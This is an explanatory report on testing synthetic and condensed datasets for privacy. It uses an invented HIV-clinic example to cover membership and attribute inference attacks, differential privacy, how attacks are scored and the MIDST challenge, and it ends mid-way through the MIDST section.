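# Membership and attribute inference tests on synthetic data: what they show about privacy

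## Synthetic data, condensed data and what an attacker wants to learn

Synthetic data is data that an algorithm generates to stand in for real records. A hospital that is not allowed to share its patients' files can publish a synthetic table with the same columns, which outside researchers can use to write code, compare methods or train models without opening a real file. In *Synthetic Data*, an explainer for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) trace the hope of protecting people's privacy with synthetic data to the statisticians Rubin and Little. They warn that synthetic data is not automatically private.

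Organisations that publish such data therefore often test it by attacking it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given person's record was among the real records used to produce the data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker guesses a value they do not know in that person's record. If the guesses are little better than chance, the organisation cites this as evidence of privacy. The strength of this evidence depends on what the attacker tried and what a failure rules out.

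### From real records to a release

In this report, "the release" means the published table, and "the generator" means the algorithm or trained model that makes it from real data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, describe the usual process in two steps. First, a training algorithm fits a generator that approximates the real table's joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. The generator then draws as many new rows as the publisher wants.

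The approximations range from crude counts to neural networks that are hard to interpret. IndHist, the simplest generator that Stadler and colleagues tested, counts how often each value occurs in each column and fills a new row by drawing every column independently. BayNet also stores dependencies between columns. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones, and nobody specifies in advance which features of the real data it will preserve.

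Condensation instead optimises a small set of artificial rows, called a condensed or distilled dataset, so that models trained on it perform like models trained on the real data. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) reduced 60,000 images of handwritten digits to ten, one per digit. A network trained on those ten reached 94% accuracy, against 99% with the full set, but it had to start from one fixed set of initial weights. With unknown random weights, a network trained on 100 images reached 80%. Images made for fixed initial weights often looked like random noise.

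Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation*, write the goal as a search for the small dataset D̃ that minimises

E[ L_val( Train(θ₀, D̃) ) ]

Here θ₀ is a random set of starting weights, Train is a fixed training procedure, and L_val is the trained model's error on validation data. No term in the formula favors rows that resemble patient records.

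A condensed dataset can be much smaller than the original. In *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models*, Thakur, Molaei and colleagues (2026) condensed 38,717 emergency-department records from Portsmouth into sets of 50 to 1,000 rows for each of two classes, patients with and without COVID-19. A model trained on 100 rows per class scored 0.894 on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.901 for the model trained on the full data.

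Whether condensed data protects patients is a separate question from whether it is useful. Thakur and colleagues argue that blending many patients into each condensed row gives "inherent, albeit informal" protection, and they add noise for formal protection. Nganjimi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, state that condensed datasets give no formal privacy guarantee by themselves.

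### Two questions about one patient

Suppose an HIV clinic holds 1,000 records, and these (invented) rows are four of them. The CD4 count, a blood measure of immune strength, falls when HIV is untreated.

| Age | Sex | Born in | Weight (kg) | CD4 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | M | England | 81 | 620 |
| 58 | F | England | 66 | 410 |
| 47 | F | Iceland | 59 | 180 |
| 29 | M | Poland | 74 | 750 |

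The clinic publishes a synthetic version of the table. A former colleague of the third patient knows her age, sex and birthplace, can guess her weight, and wants to know whether she was in the original data. Everyone in the original table has HIV, so confirming that she was in it reveals her diagnosis, even if the colleague knows none of her laboratory values. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) makes the same point about a model trained on the records of patients with one disease. But Jordon and colleagues note that finding someone in the 2021 UK census reveals almost nothing about them, whereas finding them in a study that enrolled only smokers reveals that they smoke.

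In 2008 *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* showed that anyone with a person's genotype could test whether that person had contributed to a pooled DNA sample, by comparing the genotype with the average frequencies in the pool and in a reference population. In laboratory mixtures of more than forty people, the method identified every contributor with no false positives. The result suggested that participants in genetic studies could be identified from published summary statistics. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then closed public access even to the aggregate frequencies from studies they had funded, as Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) recount in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*. Follow-up work summarised in the same article found that the test rarely gives false positives but may miss many true participants.

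The other question concerns a hidden value. The colleague may already know that the woman attends the clinic and want to learn her CD4 count. The colleague can use the release to fit a model that predicts CD4 count from the other columns, then apply it to her. But the guess may succeed only because CD4 count is related to age or weight among patients generally, in which case it would have been just as good if she had never attended the clinic. Jordon and colleagues therefore ask whether the release lets an attacker learn more about a person than if that person had not been in the data. They also list a third goal, reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers whole records without targeting anyone in particular.

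### The membership game

To measure how well an attack works, someone has to know the right answers. Stadler and colleagues, building on earlier work, set up the membership question as a game between an attacker and a data holder. The version below uses the clinic's numbers and a graded score instead of their yes or no.

1. The attacker names a candidate record, here the patient born in Iceland.
2. The data holder draws 999 other records from the population and tosses a coin. On heads the candidate joins them and is a member. On tails some other random record takes the place, and the candidate is a non-member.
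3. The data holder runs the generator on the 1,000 records and hands over the release.
4. The attacker studies the release and returns a score for the candidate, higher meaning "more likely a member". A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.
5. The data holder compares the answer with the coin, and the game starts again with fresh draws.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Membership advantage (TPR minus FPR) and AUROC each summarize these results in one number.

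Evaluators also use a version that needs less computation, with one release and many candidates. Its non-members are holdout records, which are real records that the data holder kept away from the generator. This version pools many people into a single rate, whereas the longer one estimates the risk to one specific person. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) used both in *The DCR Delusion*. For quick generators, they built 1,000 test releases per candidate, half with the candidate in the training data and half without. For diffusion models, which take far longer to train, they made ten releases per model type and tested each on 200 members and 200 non-members.

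The attacker in these games cannot query the generator that produced the published data. They must rely on statistical traces in the published rows and, as *Finding Connections* (2026) notes, in some cases on limited outside information. This information is usually reference data, meaning real records from the same population that the attacker holds for comparison. In the attack by Stadler and colleagues, the attacker had 10,000 such records, ran the generator on samples with and without the candidate, and trained a classifier to tell whether a release came from a sample that included the candidate.

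An attacker sometimes needs no classifier. Suppose the clinic uses IndHist to publish 1,000 rows, and the woman is its only patient from Iceland. Each synthetic row has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing "Iceland", so the probability that at least one row does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without her record, "Iceland" never appears. An attacker who answers "member" whenever it appears therefore has a TPR of about 63% and an FPR of zero.

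### Differential privacy

The game compares two worlds, one with a person's record and one without, and differential privacy puts a limit on how far those worlds may differ. A randomised generator M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible releases,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can multiply the probability of anything an attacker might look for in the release by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection, and together they limit the attacker's advantage in the game. Algorithms meet the condition by adding calibrated noise to what they compute from the data.

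In the clinic example, if S is the set of all releases that contain the word "Iceland", the left side of the inequality is 0.63 and the probability on the right is zero. The inequality then holds only if δ is at least 0.63, however large ε is. For comparison, Thakur and colleagues set δ at 0.00001.

The definition applies to the generator, not to a single release. Jordon and colleagues illustrate this with a query for the average age in a dataset that returns 35. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether it came from a calculation on the real records or from a program that always answers 35 and so reveals nothing about them.

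### Why "no real row was copied" answers neither question

Many commercial vendors still judge privacy by examining the released data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve vendors of synthetic data and found five that offered no differential privacy. The common checks count exact copies of real rows, or measure the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest real row in the training data. A release passes if it is no closer to the training data than holdout records are.

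Yao and colleagues attacked releases that had passed these checks. One of their datasets is an extract of 48,842 records from the US census, in which exactly one person has the native country "Holland-Netherlands", a real counterpart to the Icelandic patient. The value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's releases when that person's record was in the training data and in none when it was not. All of those releases passed every distance check. The rows containing the value were not the nearest to the person's record, because a single column contributes little to a distance summed over fifteen. The risk extended beyond this one record. With BayNet on the same census data, the attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of 1,000 records and at least 0.8 for 54 of them, and every release again passed the checks.

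A copied row, for its part, need not be a leak. A generator that knows nothing about the real data and types values at random will eventually produce any record you like, as *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) points out. Deleting such matches makes things worse, since in a large enough release a record that never turns up gives itself away by its absence. Ganev and De Cristofaro produced this effect on purpose. They drew 100,000 datasets from a known two-dimensional distribution, removed the points that lay too close to real ones, and plotted the rest. The plot had holes in it like a Swiss cheese, and in the sparse regions each hole marked a real outlier. (With many more columns the trick fails unless the attacker goes after specific records.)

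Thakur and colleagues argue that condensed rows protect privacy because they blend people's records. This argument is subtler but has a similar gap. The frequencies in a genetic study also blend data from hundreds or thousands of people, yet they revealed who had taken part. Adding one person to an average still changes it. Whether one person changes a condensed row enough for anyone to notice has to be tested, because the absence of copied records does not settle it.

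Researchers, like vendors, rely on appearances when they describe synthetic data as private. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, audited papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, only a small minority backed their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack.

### One failed attack and a limit on every attack

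Running an attack is better than measuring distances because it at least addresses the right question, but the result depends heavily on which attack one runs and on whom. Stadler and colleagues attacked IndHist releases of census data with a classifier that used simple column summaries, and its highest advantage against any candidate was 0.36. When the classifier used correlations between columns instead, the highest advantage rose above 0.68, for a different person. The choice of candidates mattered just as much. Records picked at random were close to perfectly safe, while for one outlier in a set of Texas hospital records, CTGAN's releases gave the attacker an advantage above 0.995.

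An evaluator who had tried only the weaker classifier, or only random patients, could have honestly reported that the attack did poorly. That result would have applied only to that attack on those patients, and a better attacker might have found more. Differential privacy's inequality holds for every set S, so it covers every attack on the release, including those not yet invented. A successful attack can refute a privacy claim, but supporting one this broad requires a proof about the generator and code that matches the proof.

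## How a membership attack is scored

At the end of the membership game, the attacker has given every candidate a score, and the data holder knows who was a member. Researchers have several ways to summarize this in one number. The choice matters because an attack that exposes hundreds of patients can have almost the same AUROC as random guessing.

### From a list of scores to a curve

Suppose the HIV clinic tries an attack on ten people, five of them members. These are the (invented) scores, from highest to lowest:

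| Score | Truth | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | member | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | member | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | non-member | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | member | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | member | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | non-member | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | non-member | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | member | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | non-member | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | non-member | 1 | 1 | 0 |

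Each row uses its own score as the threshold, so the attacker answers "member" for that person and everyone above them. At a threshold of 0.55, the attacker labels four of the five members and one of the five non-members as members, for a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the attacker names nobody as a member, and ends at the top right, where the attacker names everybody. As the attacker goes down the list, each member moves the curve up a step and each non-member moves it a step to the right. Random guessing gives equal TPR and FPR on average, so its average curve is the diagonal.

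AUROC is the area under this curve. Each step to the right is 0.2 wide, and the curve's heights at those steps are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Counting pairs gives the same number, because the member has the higher score in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random member outscores a random non-member, with ties counting half. It measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members overall.

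A value well below 0.5 does not indicate extra privacy. If an attack reliably scores 0.44, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and score 0.56.

### Two meanings of "membership advantage"

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined membership advantage for an attacker who answers only yes or no. Since a fair coin decides whether the candidate is a member, the probability of a correct answer is ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR). They rescale it so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1:

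Advantage = 2 × P(correct) − 1 = TPR − FPR

This number measures how much better than a coin toss one particular attacker's verdicts are. The same paper proves an upper bound on it in terms of ε. The threshold is part of the attack. In the clinic's test, an attacker who set the threshold at 0.70 beforehand has an advantage of 0.2, while one who set it at 0.55 has an advantage of 0.6.

Other evaluations try every threshold and report the largest difference, which is 0.6 here. This is the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. It is also called Youden's index or the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It describes the best possible threshold, which a real attacker could not find this way because the search requires knowing which records were in the training data.

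Papers do not always make clear which quantity they report. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) tested intensive-care records they had generated with a commercial language model. For records with ten columns, they report an AUROC of 0.4415 and a membership advantage of 0.0032, and conclude that privacy is strong. They define advantage as the maximum absolute difference between a score's probability among members and its probability among non-members.

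If the 0.0032 is the largest gap between TPR and FPR in either direction, it and the AUROC cannot both be right. AUROC minus 0.5 equals the average of TPR − FPR along the curve, and the largest gap cannot be smaller than the average, so it would have to be at least 0.058. The 0.0032 is therefore not comparable with a maximum advantage from another paper.

### Three hundred exposed patients

Suppose a hospital releases synthetic data made from the records of 30,000 patients. An attack identifies 300 of them (1%) with certainty, perhaps because they have rare values, like the woman from Iceland. It gives the other 29,700 members and 30,000 non-members random scores, all lower than those of the 300.

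A random member is one of the 300 with probability 0.01 and then always outscores a non-member. Otherwise the comparison is a coin toss. AUROC is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. At any threshold below the scores of the 300, the attack catches all of them plus the same share of the other members as of the non-members:

TPR = 0.01 + 0.99 × FPR

Subtracting FPR from TPR gives an advantage of 0.01 × (1 − FPR), which is at most 0.01. An attacker who sets the threshold so that the FPR is 0.5 gets an advantage of 0.005.

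| Measure | No leakage | 300 patients exposed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Maximum advantage | 0 | 0.01 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 10% | 10.9% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1% | 2.0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Only the bottom of the table looks alarming. At an FPR of 10%, the attacker names about 3,270 members and 3,000 non-members, so the 300 certain cases are a small share of the people named. At 0.1%, the attacker names about 330 members and 30 non-members, so more than nine in ten of the people named are members. TPR at a low FPR measures the share of members an attacker can name while rarely naming a non-member, which is close to what a patient would want to know.

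### How low false positive rates became the standard

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) did the most to make reporting this number common. Most earlier papers had reported accuracy or AUROC. The paper compares two attacks with identical accuracy. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user, which makes it practically useless.

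They then showed the problem in a real attack, which labels a record a member if the trained model makes a small error on it. The target was an image classifier trained on 25,000 photographs, with another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the smallest errors, where its labels should have been most reliable. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, and it was right about every photograph in the 1% with the largest errors. At an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members.

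AUROC hides this because it averages over every FPR. More than half of its value comes from thresholds at which the attacker labels over half of the non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the low-FPR region, and reporting TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

An attack with a higher AUROC can even identify fewer members at a low FPR. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) compares several attacks on another set of image classifiers. An attack that used a single threshold for all records had an AUROC of 0.600, while a version of LiRA, the attack Carlini's team introduced, that needs less compute had an AUROC of 0.556. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the single-threshold attack identified 0.097% of members, no better than chance, and the LiRA version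 identified 3.3%.

All of these attacks query a classifier rather than work from a published table. But the argument concerns how scores are calculated, so it also applies to published tables, and much of the recent work on synthetic tables has adopted it. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) reports TPR at 1% and 0.1% FPR alongside AUROC. *Finding Connections* uses TPR at FPRs of 0, 0.1% and 1% as its main measures and AUROC as a secondary one. In one of its tests, on synthetic data that spans several linked tables, the new attack identified about 150 of 1,000 members with no false positives, while the best older attack identified none.

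Papers still differ in how they score attacks. *MIA-EPT* (2025), also about synthetic tables, uses TPR at 10% FPR as its main metric. Its attack scored 0.204 on one generator, about twice the chance level, with an AUROC of 0.562. This is evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show whether the attacker can be sure of any one person's membership.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that TPR at a low FPR is still an average over members, so it can hide one person whom the attacker identifies every time.

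### How large a score luck can produce

Suppose a release leaks nothing at all, and an evaluator tests an attack on n members and m non-members. The scores then have nothing to do with membership, but AUROC will rarely come out at exactly 0.5. If no scores tie, its standard error is

√[ (n + m + 1) / (12 × n × m) ]

For 200 members and 200 non-members this is 0.029, so about 95% of such tests will land between 0.44 and 0.56.

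Chance also inflates maximum advantage. When nothing leaks, TPR − FPR at a threshold fixed in advance averages zero, with a standard error of up to 0.05 for 200 members and 200 non-members. Under the same conditions, an evaluator who searches for the best threshold selects the largest chance gap, which averages 0.06. Taking the absolute value as well, so that reversed attacks count, gives the usual two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which averages about 0.084 (the textbook large-sample formula gives 0.087).

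| With no leakage | 200 + 200 candidates | 10,000 + 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of AUROC | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Average maximum of TPR − FPR | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| Average maximum of \|TPR − FPR\| | 0.084 | 0.012 |

An advantage of 0.08 could thus easily arise by chance in a small test, but would be strong evidence of leakage in a large one. AUROC and advantage are both hard to interpret without the number of candidates. The AUROC of 0.4415 from Lin and colleagues would be two standard errors below chance with 200 candidates of each kind, and fourteen with 10,000. With 10,000, it would be strong evidence that the scores carry information about membership, although non-members tend to score higher than members.

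Random variation can also hide a real leak. If the attack on the 30,000-patient hospital is tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the expected AUROC of 0.505 is little more than one standard error above chance, and the 0.01 of advantage that comes from the exposed patients is about as much as random variation would produce. TPR at 0.1% FPR shows the leak far more clearly. At that threshold, the attack flags ten non-members as members. With no leakage it would also flag about ten members, give or take four or five, but with 1% of members exposed it flags about 110.

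This measure can't be calculated with 200 members and 200 non-members, because a single non-member is already 0.5% of the group. The strictest available threshold lies just above the highest-scoring non-member, and by luck alone one member on average will score above it. The sample would contain about two exposed patients, too few to distinguish from luck. Aerni and colleagues' general rule is that measuring an attack's success at an FPR of α takes on the order of 1/α trials, so an FPR of 0.1% requires at least a thousand. The 150 members in *Finding Connections* are solid by this standard, since with 1,000 non-members, luck would put about one member above them all.

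An attack's score can vary by chance with how the records are split. In *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, a paper from Italy's national statistics institute, Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026) built synthetic versions of a simulated hospital-triage table and attacked them. They divided the candidates into three parts, one for training the attacks, one for choosing the attack and its threshold, and one for the test, which had 299 members and 299 non-members. They repeated this with twenty different splits. One attack reached an AUROC of 0.548 in one split, which an evaluator with only that split might have reported as a small leak, but it averaged 0.49 over all twenty.

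The evaluation also included two controls, as more evaluations should. A classifier trained on shuffled membership labels showed what score to expect when there is no signal, and a "release" that copied the real data gave an AUROC of 1, which confirmed that the test could detect a blatant leak. The twenty splits are not independent experiments, however, because they reuse the same 993 members and 993 non-members. Even a single test on all of those candidates would have a standard error of about 0.013 in its AUROC.

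### How often a "member" verdict is right

An attacker holding a "member" verdict wants to know something that neither TPR nor FPR gives, namely the probability that this person really is a member. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, and it depends on π, the share of members among the candidates:

PPV = π × TPR / [ π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ]

If an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% is run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it labels 100 members and 10 non-members as members, so 91% of its "member" labels are correct. Most evaluations use this even split. But an attacker checking a list of local residents may face a hundred non-members for every member. Among 100 members and 10,000 non-members, the same attack labels 10 members and 100 non-members as members, so only 9% of its "member" labels are correct.

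Cutting the FPR to 0.1% at the same TPR would bring the share of "member" verdicts that are correct back up to 50%. At the 10% FPR that *MIA-EPT* uses, where its TPR is 0.204, about one "member" verdict in fifty would be correct. When there are no false positives, as with the 300 hospital patients, every "member" verdict is correct whatever the base rate.

A real attacker also has trouble hitting the FPR they aim for. Jebreel and Sánchez set their thresholds on shadow models, which are copies of the target that the attacker trains on data with known membership. For image classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, they aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. At that rate, 91% of "member" verdicts were right when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% were right when one in a hundred was. When they set the threshold using the target's own members and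 non-members, as many papers do, every "member" verdict was right whatever the base rate. They conclude that the literature has overstated how reliable such verdicts are, though they do not claim that a moderate PPV removes the risk.

A hospital should be careful about taking comfort from this, because the base rate depends on the attacker's situation, which the hospital can't control. Someone who already suspects that a neighbour attends the clinic starts from a much higher probability than one in 101. Even the verdict that is right 9% of the time raises the probability of an HIV diagnosis from 1% to 9%. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because neither depends on how common members are, which is often unknown.

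### When members and non-members differ anyway

Every measure so far compares members' scores with non-members' scores. If the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to the release, an attack can score well without any leak. Yeom and colleagues rule this out by drawing both groups from the same population, so the attacker can do better than chance only by using the trained model.

Suppose the hospital's 30,000 members were all patients before 2023, and the evaluator draws the non-members from patients who registered in 2024. If 1% of the members took a drug that regulators withdrew in 2023, an attacker can identify those 300 people with certainty, without using the release, by answering "member" for anyone who took the drug. The AUROC is 0.505 and the TPR at 0.1% FPR is 1.1%, the same as in the table of exposed patients, even though the release has leaked nothing.

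*Finding Connections* uses an extreme version to show what attacks on single tables miss. In a made-up database, every member has 100 transactions and every non-member has one. The synthetic data also has 100 per customer, and the paper's attack reaches an AUROC of 0.999. But the attack would also label any customer with 100 transactions as a member, even one the data holder had left out. The attacker has learned which population the data came from, but not whether one person's presence changed the release.

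This problem has undermined much research on large models trained on web data. A "blind" attacker who knows nothing about the model should score 0.5, yet *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that blind attackers do better on the usual test sets. Often the members come from before a cut-off date and the non-members from after it. Matching the two groups on average does not fully solve this, since outliers may still be easy to tell apart, and TPR at a low FPR picks up outliers. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) reports that current attacks on these models are largely ineffective once researchers remove such differences.

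Evaluators can check in two ways whether differences between the member and non-member populations are inflating an attack's score. *FiMMIA* (2025) trains a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using the records alone. The classifier should score about 0.5, but most of the recent text and image test sets that the paper examined failed this check. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the candidates and their labels but replaces the target with a model trained on entirely different data. Any better-than-chance accuracy against the replacement comes from population differences, so only the additional accuracy against the original target counts as leakage. For a synthetic table, the equivalent is to attack a release made from other people's records.

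A hospital has an easier remedy than the developers of web-scale models because it can split its records at random before it runs the generator. Even after a random split, evaluators often introduce a bias by dropping non-members whose rows also appear in the real data. Common rows are the most likely to be dropped, so they become scarcer among the non-members, and an attacker gains a little by guessing "member" for any common row. Yeom and colleagues avoid this by drawing non-members from the whole population, including those whose rows match a member's. Massoli and Spagnuolo did drop shared rows, but 993 of their 1,000 holdout records remained, so the effect there must be small. It could be large in a table with only three or four columns.

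## What "white-box" means, and what access to the generator adds

An evaluator who has split the records fairly and chosen a score must still decide what the attacker can see. Many evaluations describe this access as "white-box", but researchers use the term in two ways, and in one of them the attacker sees only the published rows. A failed white-box attack may therefore be weaker evidence of privacy than it sounds, because the attacker may not have had every advantage.

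### Two uses of one word

Thakur and colleagues call the attack in their hospital study white-box because the attacker has the entire condensed dataset. Most researchers reserve the term for an attacker who also has the generator's trained parameters, the numbers fitted to the real records during training. In *TAPAS*, a toolbox for attacking synthetic data, Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) call an attacker "no-box" if they know nothing about the generator, black-box if they know the algorithm and can run it on any dataset, and white-box if they also have the trained parameters.

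The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026), it means access to the generated data alone. *MIA-EPT* describes its setting as "pure black-box", although its attacker knows the generator's architecture. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several more such inconsistencies in *Synth-MIA*, a software library of attacks. Clearer names are "release-only access" for access to the published rows and "generator white-box access" for access to the generator's parameters.

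| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| The published rows, perhaps with reference data | Comparing a person's record with the rows | No-box, black-box, sometimes white-box |
| The algorithm and its settings | Training shadow models | Black-box, shadow-box |
| Queries to the trained generator | Drawing as many more rows as they like | Query access |
| The trained parameters | Measuring the generator's errors on a given record | White-box, passive white-box |
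| The training run and its random numbers | Altering the training steps or repeating them exactly | Active white-box, if the attacker can alter training |

The HIV clinic's IndHist generator shows how each kind of access helps an attacker. Its parameters are the frequencies of the values in each column. With 1,000 published rows, the attacker finds "Iceland" in about 63% of the releases made with the woman's record. If it appears, an attacker who knows the algorithm can be sure that her record was used, because IndHist never produces a value that no real record contains. An attacker who can draw 10,000 rows from the trained generator has a 99.995% chance of finding "Iceland" at least once. An attacker who holds the parameters can see that one patient in a thousand was born in Iceland, which gives a TPR of 100% with an FPR of zero.

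Researchers disagree about which of these attackers matter. *Generative clinical time series models* leaves out white-box attacks because real attackers seldom have the parameters and publishers can easily withhold them. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) makes the same objection to attacks that depend on knowing the algorithm, and recommends that publishers disclose as little about the generator as possible. But Houssiau and colleagues think it is good security practice to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm.

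This dispute matters less for a hospital testing its own release, because the hospital has the parameters and can use them in an attack whether or not an outsider could. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* describes its white-box attack more as an evaluation method than as a real threat.

### What a worst case can range over

Giving the attacker the generator's parameters makes the test as strict as possible in only one respect. The result also depends on what the attacker knows about the other records, whom they target, which dataset the generator was trained on and which attack they run.

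| What can vary | Typical white-box test | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the generator | The trained parameters | Whatever the proof counts as output, usually including the parameters |
| Knowledge of the other records | Records of similar people, none from the training data | All the other records |
| The target | People drawn at random | Any person |
| The dataset | A few real tables | Any dataset |
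| The attack | One or a few | Every possible attack |

The white-box tests in *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) are typical. The attacker has the generator's parameters and a set of similar records, but none of the records the generator was trained on. *FERMI* uses three real datasets and tests 100 random members and 100 non-members for each trained generator. These tests assume the worst case only for access to the generator, not for the datasets, the records tested or what the attacker knows about the training data.

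The other choices can matter a great deal. Stadler and colleagues found that random patients were almost perfectly safe, while one outlier was almost perfectly exposed. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) varied both access and dataset for generators that are meant to satisfy differential privacy. They converted each attack's error rates into a lower bound on the true ε, so a higher bound means the attack exposed more leakage.

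Attacks on MST, a generator with a stated ε of 4, gave a bound of 0.00 when they used the published rows and knowledge of the algorithm, while an attack on the parameters gave 3.10. The bound also depended on the dataset. For one version of PrivBayes, another generator, an attack that did not use the parameters gave a bound of 1.38, which rose to 2.64 when the tiny test dataset already contained a copy of the target's record.

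Differential privacy covers the worst case in every row of the table. Its inequality holds for every attack and every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record. It therefore holds even if the attacker knows all the other records, and even for the most vulnerable target and dataset. The proof usually concerns the step that fits the generator to the real records. Anything computed from the fitted generator without going back to those records has the same guarantee, a property known as post-processing. This includes the release and any number of further synthetic rows.

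It does not cover an attacker who knows the random numbers behind the noise. Annamalai and colleagues found that one library's version of the generator DPWGAN always used the same seed, the starting number from which a computer derives its random numbers. Every run on the same data therefore gave the same output. An attacker who knew the seed and all the other records could run the program with and without the target's record and see which output matched the release.

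### Inside a diffusion model

Much of the recent work on white-box attacks against synthetic tables concerns diffusion models. These produce a row by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, the algorithm takes a real row x₀, with its values converted to numbers on a common scale, and mixes it with a random noise vector z:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

The number ᾱ_t shrinks as the timestep t grows, so later timesteps contain more noise. A neural network then predicts the noise from the mixture, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared error:

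ℓ(x₀, t, z) = ‖ z − z_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

Training reduces this error specifically on members' rows, so members tend to have lower errors than non-members. Suppose the Icelandic patient's CD4 count is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, ᾱ_t is 0.9 and the noise is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.949 × (−1.5) + 0.316 × 0.5 = −1.26. A network that has learned only that CD4 counts follow a bell curve would predict noise of −0.40, a squared error of 0.81. A network that has trained on her record many times might predict 0.3, a squared error of 0.04.

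One such error proves little. It depends on the noise that the attacker happened to draw, and unusual patients are harder to reconstruct whether or not they were in the training data. The attacker has to know what error to expect from a non-member. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, learn this from shadow models:

1. The attacker obtains shadow models of the target.
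2. They fix 300 noise vectors and seven timesteps between 5 and 100.
3. On the shadow models, they measure each member's and non-member's error for all 2,100 combinations of noise and timestep.
4. They train a small neural network to distinguish members from non-members by these 2,100 errors.
5. They measure the candidate's 2,100 errors on the target model, and the small network turns them into a membership score.

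From this, the attacker learns what non-members' errors look like in general, but not what error to expect for a non-member as unusual as this patient. An attacker with more computing power could find that out by training some shadow models with her record and some without it.

Without the parameters, the attacker can train a new diffusion model on the published rows and measure that model's errors instead. This works because the published rows tend to represent members better than non-members, but the signal is weaker. Mahyar and colleagues tested both attacks on TabDDPM, a diffusion model for single tables, using a Californian census table. At an FPR of 10%, they identified 64% of members with the parameters and 35% without them.

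### The MIDST challenge

The largest public comparison of the two kinds of access is the MIDST challenge, which the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, ran for the SaTML conference in 2025. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The targets were three diffusion models, TabDDPM and TabSyn for single tables and ClavaDDPM for several linked tables. The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank.

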